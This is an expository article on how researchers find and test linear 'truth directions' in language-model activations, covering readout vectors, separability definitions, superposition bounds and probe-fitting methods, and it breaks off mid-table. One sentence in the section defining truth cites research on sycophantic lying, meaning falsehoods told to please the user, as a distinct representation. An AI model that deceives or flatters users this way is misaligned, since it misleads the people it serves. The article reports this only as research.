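# Linear representation of truth in neural networks and how linear readouts are tested

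## Activations, directions and the dot product

A neural network represents a property of its input *linearly* when a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, with one fixed list of weights, gives the value of that property. Truth is a much-studied case in language models. A model that processes "The city of Paris is in France" holds different internal numbers from one that processes "The city of Paris is in Japan", and for many plain factual statements researchers have found a single weighted sum that separates the true ones from the false ones. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes a growing body of such work and notes that weighted sums fitted to affirmative statements fail on negated ones. How much it means to find a weighted sum that separates true from false statements depends on how researchers choose the weights and test the result.

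### From a sentence to a vector

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, follow one token through a transformer, the architecture of the GPT, Gemini and Claude models. The model first replaces the token with a list of numbers, its embedding, which carries no information about the words around it. The list then passes through a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network that processes each token's list separately. After the last block, a final step turns the list into a score for every possible next token.

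Each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the *residual stream*. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

An *activation vector*, written h(x), is the list of d numbers that a network holds at one layer and one token position while it processes the input x. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly examines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and d = 4,096. If each of the seven words in "The city of Paris is in France." is one token, and so is the full stop, the model produces 8 × 32 = 256 activation vectors for the sentence, or a little over a million numbers. Nobody can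 interpret these by eye. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) prints a sentence as a grammatical tree next to the same sentence as a vector of about fifty numbers, beginning 0.15164, 0.30177, −0.016763, and a reader can't see any sign of the tree in those numbers.

A study has to pick a layer and a token position. The layer matters a lot. Poulis and colleagues could separate true from false statements about cities in early to middle layers, but they could do this for arithmetic statements only in much later layers. A common choice of position is the last token.

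### Why researchers read the full stop

Attention in these models lets a token draw on the tokens before it but not those after it, so the vector over "Paris" cannot depend on whether the sentence will end in "France" or "Japan". The statement becomes true or false only at the country name. Poulis and colleagues therefore use the vector at the final position, which is a full stop in all their datasets.

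The full stop's second advantage over the country name is that it is the same mark in every statement, so any differences in its vector between statements, apart from those due to position, must have arrived through attention. In *The Geometry of Truth*, which supplied the data for much of the later work on truth, Marks and Tegmark (2024) found that when they used the last word instead, the largest differences between vectors sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false.

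They also had experimental evidence. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and ran the model again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Then they copied activation vectors from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one layer and one position at a time, and recorded how far each copy shifted the answer from FALSE towards TRUE. The copies had an effect in three places, which were the city name, the end of the statement and its full stop, and the end of the whole prompt, where the model forms its answer. The activations at the end of the statement are the natural candidate for a stored truth value.

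Other work supports the idea that punctuation tokens store information about the preceding text. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Curt Tigges and colleagues compared the effect of replacing activations at full stops with the effect of replacing them at the preceding phrases that expressed the sentiment. The ratio of the first effect to the second was 0.29 when no irrelevant tokens followed the phrase and 1.15 when 22 did, so the full stop mattered more than the phrase in the longer text. In *LLM-Microscope* (2025), Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues found that articles, commas and other seemingly minor tokens carry a surprising amount of context.

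But this pattern doesn't hold for all models or all statements. LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model Marks and Tegmark tested, showed it for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish vocabulary. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models on short reasoning puzzles, then set either the activations at full stops and question marks to zero, or all the others. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, the punctuation tokens were both necessary and sufficient for the model to answer. The same was true of one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and none in Gemma. If a test doesn't find truth information at the full stop, the information may therefore be at another token.

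### The dot product and the flat boundary

The weighted sum has a name. The *dot product* of two lists of equal length multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results:

w·h(x) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

The fixed list w is the *readout vector*, and the resulting number is the *projection*, or score, of the input x. To turn the score into a yes or no, we choose a *threshold* τ and count the property as present when the score exceeds τ.

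For example, in three dimensions, let w = (1, 2, 2). An input with activation vector h = (2, −1, 3) has a score of 1×2 + 2×(−1) + 2×3 = 6, and an input with activation vector (2, 2, −2) has a score of 1×2 + 2×2 + 2×(−2) = 2. With a threshold of τ = 3, the first input is classified as having the property and the second is not.

The points whose score is exactly 3 form a flat plane perpendicular to w. If a and b are any two of these points, then w·a = w·b, so w·(a − b) = 0, which means the line between them is at a right angle to w. The length of w is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the plane crosses the line along w at a distance of τ/3 = 1 from the origin. Measured along w, the first input is 6/3 = 2 units from the origin, beyond the plane, and the second is 2/3 of a unit away, short of the plane.

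Moving an activation parallel to the plane does not change its score. For example, adding (2, −1, 0) to the first activation vector gives (4, −2, 3), whose score is still 4 − 4 + 6 = 6. Doubling both w and τ also leaves every input on the same side of the plane. The length of w is therefore a matter of convention, and researchers speak of a truth *direction* because what matters is where w points.

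With d dimensions instead of three, the boundary is a *hyperplane*, a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions that divides the space in two. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an activation vector can move in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score. The score therefore discards almost everything else in the vector, and sentences about very different cities can receive nearly the same score. A readout vector and a threshold, fitted to activations with known labels, form a *linear probe*.

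### Why directions might carry meaning

There is no obvious reason why a hyperplane should capture a property as abstract as truth. The usual argument for expecting this starts from how neurons compute. An artificial neuron takes the dot product of its weights with the vector it receives, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The weights and constant therefore define a hyperplane. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that if a property lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in a single step, whereas a property stored in a curved arrangement would take more than one. It adds that the simplest computations also tend to produce directions, because a neuron whose weights act as a template responds more strongly the better its input matches.

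This makes directions likely but not necessary. Elhage and colleagues point out that a network with layers to spare could build nonlinear representations and use several layers to recover the information. They base their claim that networks mostly avoid this on an intuition about efficiency.

Elhage and colleagues (2021) observe that if one rotated the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that connect to it, the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no special reason to expect any single entry in an activation vector to mean something, which is why researchers look for directions instead.

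A linear readout also does not imply that the network computed the answer linearly. Suppose every word contributed a fixed amount to a truth score. The two true statements that pair Paris with France and Tokyo with Japan would then have the same combined score as the two false ones that pair Paris with Japan and Tokyo with France, because the four names are the same. No threshold could then put both true statements above it and both false ones below. The network has to combine the city with the country in some nonlinear way before the result can lie along a direction. McCoy and colleagues make a similar point about word order, noting that a plain sum of word vectors would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same representation. Consistent with this, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that classifiers trained only on the wording of true and false statements did little better than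 chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets.

### From word arithmetic to probes

The idea that directions carry meaning became widely known through word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a small network learns for each word. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), Mikolov, Yih and Zweig found that each relation between words corresponds to a characteristic offset between their vectors. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) contains the famous example, in which the vector for "King" minus the vector for "Man" plus the vector for "Woman" is closest to the vector for "Queen". In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), the same arithmetic works for capital cities, and "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closest to "Paris".

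Three years later, Alain and Bengio (2016) studied the hidden layers of image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer, without letting it influence the network, and compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block, falling at almost every step. A linear probe measures how accessible a property is, which can improve with depth even though a later layer cannot contain more information about the photograph than an earlier one. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with the same lion as a page of raw computer code. The code holds more information, but a person in danger from the lion could only make use of the picture.

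Researchers began looking for representations of truth in language models around 2023. Azaria and Mitchell trained nonlinear classifiers on a model's activations to detect false statements, and Li and colleagues trained linear ones. Burns and colleagues found a direction for truth without using labels. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on statements containing the word "not", and Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets with that failure in mind.

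### What "true" means, and the city statements

Marks and Tegmark use "truth" to mean only the factuality of a declarative sentence, and the rest of this discussion does the same. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false, whoever says it and for whatever reason. A question with its answer, such as "What country is Paris in? France", has no truth value in this sense. Truth is also distinct from honesty, which concerns the speaker. Someone who says "I like that plan" without liking it is being deceptive. Compliance is also separate, since a model told to answer incorrectly complies by writing that Paris is in Egypt, but the sentence is still false. Poulis and colleagues likewise distinguish the truth of a statement in a model's input from the correctness of the text the model then generates.

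Some evidence supports keeping the definition narrow. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the later stages of training move the representation of sycophantic lying (falsehoods told to please the user) further from those of other kinds of truth and falsehood, so a result about city names may not carry over to lies. The definition is still ambiguous because most people also believe simple, uncontroversial facts, and the datasets don't separate truth from common belief.

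Two datasets recur throughout the literature. The first is *cities*, which Marks and Tegmark built by filling in the template "The city of [city] is in [country]". They took cities of more than 500,000 people from a public list and dropped city-states, cities that share a name with another on the list, and cities outside a chosen set of well-known countries. Each city supplies one true statement and one false one, for 1,496 in all. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true statements. Otherwise, sentences ending in "China" would have been mostly true, and a probe could have scored well by reacting to the word. The statements are meant to be uncontroversial, but one of their examples of a true statement places Sevastopol in Ukraine, which is its status in international law, though Russia has controlled the city since 2014.

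The second dataset, *neg_cities*, inserts "not" into every statement of the first, which reverses every label.

| Statement | Dataset | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Baghdad is in Iraq. | cities | true |
| The city of Baghdad is in China. | cities | false |
| The city of Baghdad is not in Iraq. | neg_cities | false |
| The city of Baghdad is not in China. | neg_cities | true |

Poulis and colleagues were still using both sets in 2026, in versions of 1,594 statements each. The sets are useful because they are paired. The first and third rows both put "Baghdad" with its own country, "Iraq", but only the first row is true. A direction that tracked only the association between a city and its country would classify every statement in *cities* correctly and every statement in *neg_cities* incorrectly.

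## What it means for a property to be linearly represented

Researchers who call truth "linearly represented" can mean different things. The talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* identifies at least three meanings in the literature. Some researchers may mean only that the dot product of the network's activation vector with some fixed vector is higher for true statements than for false ones. Others may mean that the network builds its activation vectors by adding up one vector per property, or that later layers use the value of that dot product. These claims need different evidence, and a network can satisfy some of them without the others.

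### Three definitions of a linear readout

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, define three ways to read off a property y(x) that equals 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. The weakest requirement on a single readout vector is *linear separability*. A property is linearly separable if some w gives every positive example a higher score than every negative one:

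w·h(x₀) < w·h(x₁) whenever y(x₀) = 0 and y(x₁) = 1

On any finite set of statements, a threshold between the two groups of scores then classifies every statement correctly. The definition puts no condition on the size of the scores or the gap between the groups, so scores of 0.4999 for all false statements and 0.5001 for all true ones would satisfy it.

A stricter definition requires the score to estimate the property. A property is *ε-linearly represented* if, for some small number ε,

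|w·h(x) − y(x)| < ε for every input x

Hänni and colleagues also allow a constant in the score, which they treat as part of w. With ε = 0.1, every false statement scores between −0.1 and 0.1, and every true one scores between 0.9 and 1.1. The two groups are at least 1 − 2ε = 0.8 apart. This gap is positive for any ε below one half, so the property is also linearly separable in those cases.

The remaining definition passes the scores through a *ReLU*, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. It applies to m properties at once. If y(x) is the list of their m values and the rows of a matrix W are their readout vectors, the properties are *ReLU-linearly represented* when

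E‖y(x) − ReLU(W h(x))‖ < ε

where E is the average over inputs and ‖·‖ is the length of the list of errors. This is more lenient than the previous definition because the ReLU removes any error that pushes a score below zero, and because the average tolerates large errors on rare inputs.

Suppose, for example, that a network stores two properties in a single number h. The first property adds 1 to h and the second subtracts 1. ReLU(h) then recovers the first property and ReLU(−h) recovers the second, unless both are present, in which case h = 0 and both readings are wrong. If each property is independently present in 1% of inputs, they coincide once in 10,000 inputs, and the average error is only about 0.00014. But the pair fails the stricter definition for any small ε, because an input with both properties has the same h as an input with neither. For the same reason, neither property is linearly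 separable over all inputs, so the three definitions can't be ranked from weakest to strictest.

### Why separability is weak

The gap between scores matters when a later layer has to combine properties. Suppose a layer should detect statements that are both true and about geography. If the two scores s₁ and s₂ are exactly 0 or 1, one neuron can do this by computing ReLU(s₁ + s₂ − 1), which is 1 when both properties are present and 0 otherwise. If each score is within ε of its correct value, the neuron's output is within 2ε of the correct answer. Hänni and colleagues prove that a small MLP layer can always combine two ε-linearly represented properties with AND or OR, though the error may grow.

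Separability doesn't guarantee this. Their counterexample is a square of points whose coordinates x₁ and x₂ run from −1 to 1. One property is present when x₁ > 0 and the other when x₂ > 0, so both are linearly separable. But the point (0.001, 0.5) has both properties, while (−0.001, 0.5), which is 0.002 away, has only one, and the square contains pairs that are even closer. A layer with fixed weights can magnify differences only by a limited factor, so however wide it is, some pairs will be too close for it to give an output near 1 for one point and near 0 for the other.

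Hänni and colleagues go further and state that after any such layer, no hyperplane separates the points with both properties from the rest. This is wrong for their example, because the smaller of the two coordinates is positive exactly when both are, and three neurons can compute it as ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Their argument rules out a dependable gap between the two groups, but not a hyperplane that separates them. Losing the gap is still a serious problem for a network, because any disturbance larger than the gap can reverse the answer.

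A probe that classifies all 1,496 *cities* statements correctly shows that the true and false statements in that set are separable. Whether a later layer could make much use of that separation depends on how far apart the scores for true and false statements are, which accuracy doesn't measure.

### Representation and accessibility

All three definitions concern reading. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, distinguish this from a claim about how the activation vector is put together. *Linear representation* means that the activation is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each property, weighted by the properties' values:

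h(x) = y₁(x)v₁ + y₂(x)v₂ + … + y_m(x)v_m

*Linear accessibility* means that each property has a readout vector with wᵢ·h(x) ≈ yᵢ(x). The vᵢ are the representation vectors. If the first claim holds, then substituting the sum into the dot product shows what a readout vector will pick up:

wᵢ·h(x) = yᵢ(x)(wᵢ·vᵢ) + the sum of yⱼ(x)(wᵢ·vⱼ) over all other properties j

The *interference* of property j with property i is wᵢ·vⱼ, the amount the score for i changes when j goes from absent to present. An accurate readout needs wᵢ·vᵢ to be close to 1 and the interference to be close to 0.

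An example with two dimensions and two properties makes this concrete. Let truth have the representation vector (1, 0), and let some topic, such as geography, have the representation vector (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, but they aren't perpendicular. An obvious way to read truth is to use its own representation vector as the readout vector, which gives

(1, 0)·h = truth + 0.6·topic

The readout vector w = (1, −0.75) avoids interference from the topic because its dot product with the topic vector is 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, while its dot product with the truth vector is still 1.

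| Statement | h | Score with (1, 0) | Score with (1, −0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| false, off topic | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| false, on topic | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| true, off topic | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| true, on topic | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1 |

Both readout vectors separate true from false statements here, but only (1, −0.75) gives the value of truth alone. The best readout vector for a property should be perpendicular to the representation vectors of the other properties, so it can differ from the vector that the network adds when the property is present. Likewise, (0, 1.25) reads the topic without being affected by truth. Removing the interference from the truth readout also magnifies random noise in the activations by a quarter, because (1, −0.75) has length 1.25 instead of 1.

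The two vectors for one property can be much further apart than this. Garg and colleagues give a construction in which every property can be read to within a small error, even though each readout vector is almost perpendicular to its own representation vector. They start from nearly perpendicular vectors cᵢ of length 1, one per property, plus two extra ones, a and b, and set vᵢ = cᵢ + λa and wᵢ = cᵢ + λb. With λ = 3, the cosine between vᵢ and wᵢ is about 0.1, while the representation vectors of any two different properties have a cosine of about 0.9. Someone looking only at the representation vectors would conclude that the network hardly distinguished the properties.

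This arrangement requires long vectors. Garg and colleagues also prove that if all the representation and readout vectors have lengths close to 1 and the errors are small, each readout vector must nearly coincide with its representation vector, and the vectors for different properties must be nearly perpendicular. So linear readability implies the common picture of one clean direction per property only with an added assumption about the vectors' lengths.

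### How many properties fit

Two properties in two dimensions can both have perfect readout vectors as long as their representation vectors aren't parallel. Adding a third property always causes some interference. For m properties, the products wᵢ·vⱼ form a table with m rows and m columns. Perfect readout requires ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and vectors with fewer than m dimensions can't produce that table.

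A network that stores more properties than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*, has to tolerate interference between them. It can do so if few properties are present at once. This is plausible for language, since a sentence about Baghdad is unrelated to most of the properties a model stores. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions d a network needs to store m properties when at most k of them are present in any one input.

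The number of dimensions needed depends on the decoder. If the decoder can be nonlinear, about k·log(m/k) dimensions suffice. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. The decoder in that result picks the list of property values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all the lists that could have produced the activation. If the decoder must be a dot product, the number of dimensions needed is roughly quadratic in k. Garg and colleagues prove that a constant times k²·log m dimensions suffice and that a constant times (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary, where the constants depend on the allowed error ε.

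Suppose each property's readout vector equals its representation vector, all vectors have length 1, and no two have a dot product larger than μ. Then k other properties can together shift a property's score by at most kμ. Keeping this shift below ε on every input requires dot products no larger than ε/k.

Smaller overlaps also require more dimensions. If every entry of every vector is +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen at random, the dot product of two vectors is an average of d random signs, which typically has a size of about 1/√d. Halving the overlaps therefore takes four times as many dimensions, so d has to grow like 1/μ², or k²/ε². The logarithm appears because m properties form about m²/2 pairs, all of which must have small overlaps at the same time.

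By the formula from the proof, about 22,000 dimensions are enough for a million properties when ten are present at once and ε = 0.5. Increasing the number of properties to a billion would raise this only to about 33,000, whereas keeping a million properties but having twenty present at once would raise it to about 88,000.

Choosing the vectors more cleverly doesn't help much. Garg and colleagues show that if d is too small, at least one readout vector must have interference larger than ε/k with at least 2k other properties. At least k of those shift the score in the same direction, so an input that contains just those k properties has an error above ε. They also show that nearly the same lower bound applies when the score only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold, and that applying a ReLU or a similar function after the dot product doesn't lower the bound. The weak requirement of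 separability therefore requires about as many dimensions as the strict one.

But these bounds hold for the worst possible input. Randomly chosen overlaps have random signs and partly cancel, so k properties typically shift a score by about √(k/d) rather than k/√d. With ten other properties present in 4,096 dimensions, the shift is about 0.05. If occasional mistakes are acceptable, as the ReLU-linear definition allows, a network needs far fewer dimensions than the quadratic bound suggests.

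Interference can be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct lists of which of 10,000 words occur in Wikipedia passages. Words that tend to occur together received overlapping vectors, so the presence of "December" raised the network's estimate for "Christmas", usually correctly. The same could happen with truth. If most of the on-topic statements in a dataset were true, the extra 0.6 from the topic would usually push scores in the right direction, and (1, 0) would seem to work well as a readout vector. In a dataset without that correlation, the same 0.6 would push the scores of false on-topic statements in the wrong direction. Prieto and colleagues note that the overlaps reflect correlations in the training data and fit new examples less well when those correlations change.

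### Addition, scaling and a consistent direction

Some researchers want "linear" to mean more than that a linear function can read the property. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah proposes two conditions. *Composition as addition* means that when several properties are present, their vectors add up. *Intensity as scaling* means that a stronger presence of a property lengthens its vector without changing its direction. Olah considers a third condition, that a linear function can recover the intensity up to some noise, but is unsure whether it belongs in the definition.

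Scaling matters even for a property that is either present or absent, because other properties may vary in strength. In the two-property example, a false statement with the topic at strength 2 has the activation (1.2, 1.6). The readout vector (1, 0) gives 1.2 for this statement and only 1 for a true off-topic statement, so it no longer separates true from false. The vector (1, −0.75) still gives 0 for the false statement.

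Olah's conditions allow a property to take up more than one dimension. Researchers have found that some language models place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. The circle can satisfy both conditions if each day's vector adds to the vectors for other properties and gets longer, without changing direction, as the intensity grows. Olah thinks a network that broke these conditions would be a much bigger problem for interpretability than one that represents properties in several dimensions.

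Plain factual statements are either true or false, so the addition condition is the easier one to test on them. This condition implies that changing a statement from false to true always adds the same vector, whichever city the statement mentions. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) names two versions of this requirement. Under *additive linearity*, the activation always changes by the same vector v. Under *directional linearity*, it always changes by αv, where the number α may differ from case to case.

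A good readout vector doesn't guarantee that the change from false to true has the same direction for every topic, or that the change for one topic works as a readout for another. Suppose all false statements have the activation (0, 0), while true statements about Europe have (1, 3) and true statements about Asia have (1, −3). The vector w = (1, 0) separates true from false statements without error. But the two changes from false to true have a cosine of −0.8, so they point in largely opposite directions. With the European change (1, 3) as the readout vector, true statements about Asia would score 1 − 9 = −8, while false statements would score 0.

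Sonthalia and colleagues found a milder version of this in 46 image networks. They studied the change from "two" to "three" in pictures of dots, fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. Within each kind of picture, they paired images of two with similar images of three, took the difference in activations for each pair, and measured how well these differences lined up. The differences lined up better than a random baseline in every case within one kind of picture, but in only 46.9% of cases between different kinds. In a network trained with ordinary labels, the average cosine was 0.50 within pictures of dots but 0.04 between the direction for dots and the changes for fingers. For SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text, the figures were 0.68 and 0.28.

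Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, turn the same idea into a graded score. They take the average change for a property in one context, u_A, and in another context, u_B, and call the cosine between them α. When α = 1, the property is linear in the sense of a fixed direction. They also derive how α affects a readout vector that points along u_A when one applies it in context B:

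error rate ≈ Φ(−α‖u_B‖ / 2σ)

Here σ is the spread of scores within each class in context B, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The formula assumes roughly normal scores and a threshold halfway between the two classes in the new context. If ‖u_B‖/2σ = 2, the error rate is 2% for α = 1, 16% for α = 0.5 and 50% for α = 0. A readout vector can therefore do better than chance in a new context when the directions are only partly aligned, but it makes many more mistakes than it would if they were fully aligned.

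### Whether the network uses the property

A property can satisfy any of these conditions without affecting what the network does. Hänni and colleagues prove an example of this. They consider a layer with random weights that takes binary properties as input, only a few of which are present at once. If the layer is wide enough, then almost certainly, for every pair of properties, a dot product with the layer's output can show whether both are present, within a small error. The layer is untrained, and no later computation uses any of the pairs. Hänni and colleagues conclude that finding a property with a linear probe may not be strong evidence that the model uses it.

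*Use* is therefore a separate claim, which researchers test by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

### A definition that evidence can refute

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report that 612 papers had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. They sort versions of the hypothesis by what would count against them. The *strong* version holds that every property a network uses lies along a direction, which is contradicted by the finding that networks represent weekdays in a circle. The *weak* version holds that some properties lie along a direction. Many findings support it, but none can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the hypothesis didn't cover the property that failed.

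Park, Choe and Veitch propose a further version, which they call *causal*. It concerns pairs that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", and claims that the differences within these pairs lie in a shared subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues connect the three claims mathematically, but Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only a model's last layer. Most probing experiments find the clearest results in the middle layers.

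Lee and colleagues propose to replace the general hypothesis with claims about one property at a time. Such a claim has to name the model, the layer and position, the property, the distribution D from which the inputs come, a measure of error ℓ and a tolerance ε. The property is linearly represented there if some W and b satisfy

E[ℓ(W h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε for x drawn from D

If ℓ is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, the left-hand side is one minus the accuracy. For truth, a claim of this form might be that a linear probe on the full stop at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly classifies at least 95% of statements like those in *cities*. The purpose of the proposal is to make claims that an experiment could show to be false, as it could here. Lee and colleagues add a separate definition of use, which requires a specified intervention on the activation to change the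 output in the corresponding way.

OthelloGPT, a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, illustrates why a claim of linear representation has to specify the property exactly. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, which suggested that the model didn't represent the board linearly. But linear probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

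This definition is still fairly lenient. Anyone can meet it by choosing a large enough tolerance, and it averages over inputs, whereas Hänni and colleagues' ε-linear definition covers every input. Lee and colleagues call this a definition of "representation formation", but it corresponds to what Garg and colleagues call accessibility. The definition doesn't require the activation to be a sum of one vector per property.

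### Why cosine similarity needs an extra choice

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort the meanings differently, by the kind of mathematical object each involves. A *displacement* is a difference between activations, such as the change from false to true. *Decoding* involves a readout vector. *Superposition* involves the whole sum of weighted representation vectors. A property with several dimensions corresponds to a *subspace*, such as the plane that contains the circle of weekdays. Displacements and readout vectors can both be written as lists of d numbers, but they change differently when the same activations are described in new coordinates. The "group action" in the title is the rule for how each kind of object changes.

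Suppose an invertible matrix A turns every activation h into Ah. A displacement v then becomes Av, and a readout vector w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give every input the same score as before. In the two-property example, let A turn (h₁, h₂) into (h₁ − 0.75h₂, 1.25h₂). The truth vector is still (1, 0), but the topic vector changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1), and the readout vector for truth changes from (1, −0.75) to (1, 0). All four statements in the table keep their scores of 0 or 1.

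The angles, however, have changed. The cosine between the truth and topic vectors went from 0.6 to 0, and the cosine between the readout and representation vectors for truth went from 0.8 to 1. If the next layer began by undoing A, the network would produce the same outputs as before, so we can't determine from the outputs which angles are right.

Comparing directions by cosine requires choosing an *inner product*, a rule that assigns lengths and angles to vectors. The usual choice is the dot product in the model's own coordinates. A readout doesn't require this choice, because it only turns an activation into a number, and that number stays the same under any change of coordinates as long as the readout vector is changed to match. Yao and colleagues find that researchers often overlook the choice of inner product when they compute cosines between probe vectors and displacements, or add a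 probe vector to an activation as if it were a displacement.

Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model, but they argue that anyone who wants to draw a more general conclusion from them should check that they stay the same across training runs. How arbitrary the angles are also depends on where one measures them. An attention layer compares vectors called queries and keys through their dot products. In the standard design, one can transform the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its transposed inverse without changing what the model computes, so one can learn little about the model's behaviour from the cosine between two keys. This transformation does not affect the residual stream, where most studies of truth take their activations.

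Park and colleagues chose an inner product that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. Golechha and colleagues objected that directions in a high-dimensional space tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway, and that rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction can produce the same effect. The matrix A above made truth and topic perpendicular by design, so perpendicular directions may mean little on their own. Similarly, a low cosine between two readout vectors for truth doesn't establish that they measure different things. Comparing the scores they give to the same statements tests this more directly and requires no inner product.

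## How a readout vector is found

The two-property example gave the representation vectors for truth, (1, 0), and topic, (0.6, 0.8), so one can work out by hand that (1, −0.75) reads truth without interference. Researchers who study a real model don't know these vectors, so they have to estimate w from labelled statements and the activations the model produces for them.

### The procedure

Poulis and colleagues followed a typical procedure in their experiments on *cities*. They recorded the activation at the full stop of every statement and kept 30% of the statements for testing, which left 1,116 for training. At each layer, they averaged the training activations and subtracted this average, μ, from the activations. They then fitted w to the training statements and scored the test statements with w·(h(x) − μ).

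Separate test statements are essential because the activations have more dimensions than there are training statements. Unless the points are specially arranged, some hyperplane separates 1,116 points in 4,096 dimensions even if the labels are random, so perfect accuracy on the training statements would not be evidence that the readout tracks truth.

A random split into training and test data isn't always enough. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes on activations from a model reasoning step by step. The probes predicted whether copying an activation into a second run, in which the model answers directly, would make that answer correct. Activations from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so the researchers split the data by question and tested each probe only on questions not used to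 train it.

Subtracting the mean also sets a threshold. The score w·(h − μ) is positive exactly when w·h exceeds w·μ. If half of the statements are true, μ lies halfway between the mean true activation μ⁺ and the mean false activation μ⁻, so the threshold w·μ is the midpoint between the two classes' average values of w·h.

To compare ways of fitting w, suppose that truth and topic in the two-property example are independent and each equal 1 with probability 0.5. Suppose also that each of the two numbers in h includes random noise with a variance of 0.01.

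### Difference in means

The simplest method takes the difference between the two class means:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Marks and Tegmark call a probe with this vector a *mass-mean* probe. Computing the vector takes two averages and a subtraction, with no optimisation. In the example, half of the statements in each class are on topic, so the topic adds half of (0.6, 0.8) to both means. This gives μ⁺ = (1.3, 0.4) and μ⁻ = (0.3, 0.4). The difference is (1, 0), which is the representation vector for truth.

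The topic cancels here because it is equally common among true and false statements. If 80% of the true statements and 20% of the false ones were on topic, the difference would be (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.36, 0.48), a mixture of the truth and topic vectors. Difference in means recovers the representation vector only when all other properties have the same average in both classes, so the method depends heavily on a carefully built dataset.

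Even with balanced data, (1, 0) is not the best classifier. False statements score about 0 off topic and 0.6 on topic, while true ones score about 1 and 1.6, so the midpoint threshold is 0.8. The false on-topic statements and the true off-topic ones are only 0.2 from the threshold, or two standard deviations of the noise, and about 2.3% of them are misclassified. The other half of the statements are eight standard deviations away, so the overall accuracy is about 98.9%.

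### Correcting for the spread within each class

Most of the variation within each class comes from the topic, which is irrelevant to truth, and a better readout vector would take this into account. The *within-class covariance matrix*, Σ, records how the activations vary around their own class mean. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual numbers in h, and the other entries measure how pairs of numbers vary together. In the example, the topic and the noise give

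Σ = 0.25 × [0.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64] + [0.01, 0; 0, 0.01] = [0.10, 0.12; 0.12, 0.17]

where the semicolons separate the rows. The corrected vector is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

which is proportional to (0.17, −0.12), or about (1, −0.71). This is *Fisher's linear discriminant*, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. It maximises the squared distance between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the variance of the scores within them:

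(w·(μ⁺ − μ⁻))² / (wᵀΣw)

| Readout vector | Change in score from topic | Noise in score (standard deviation) | Fisher's ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.100 | 10.0 | 98.9% |
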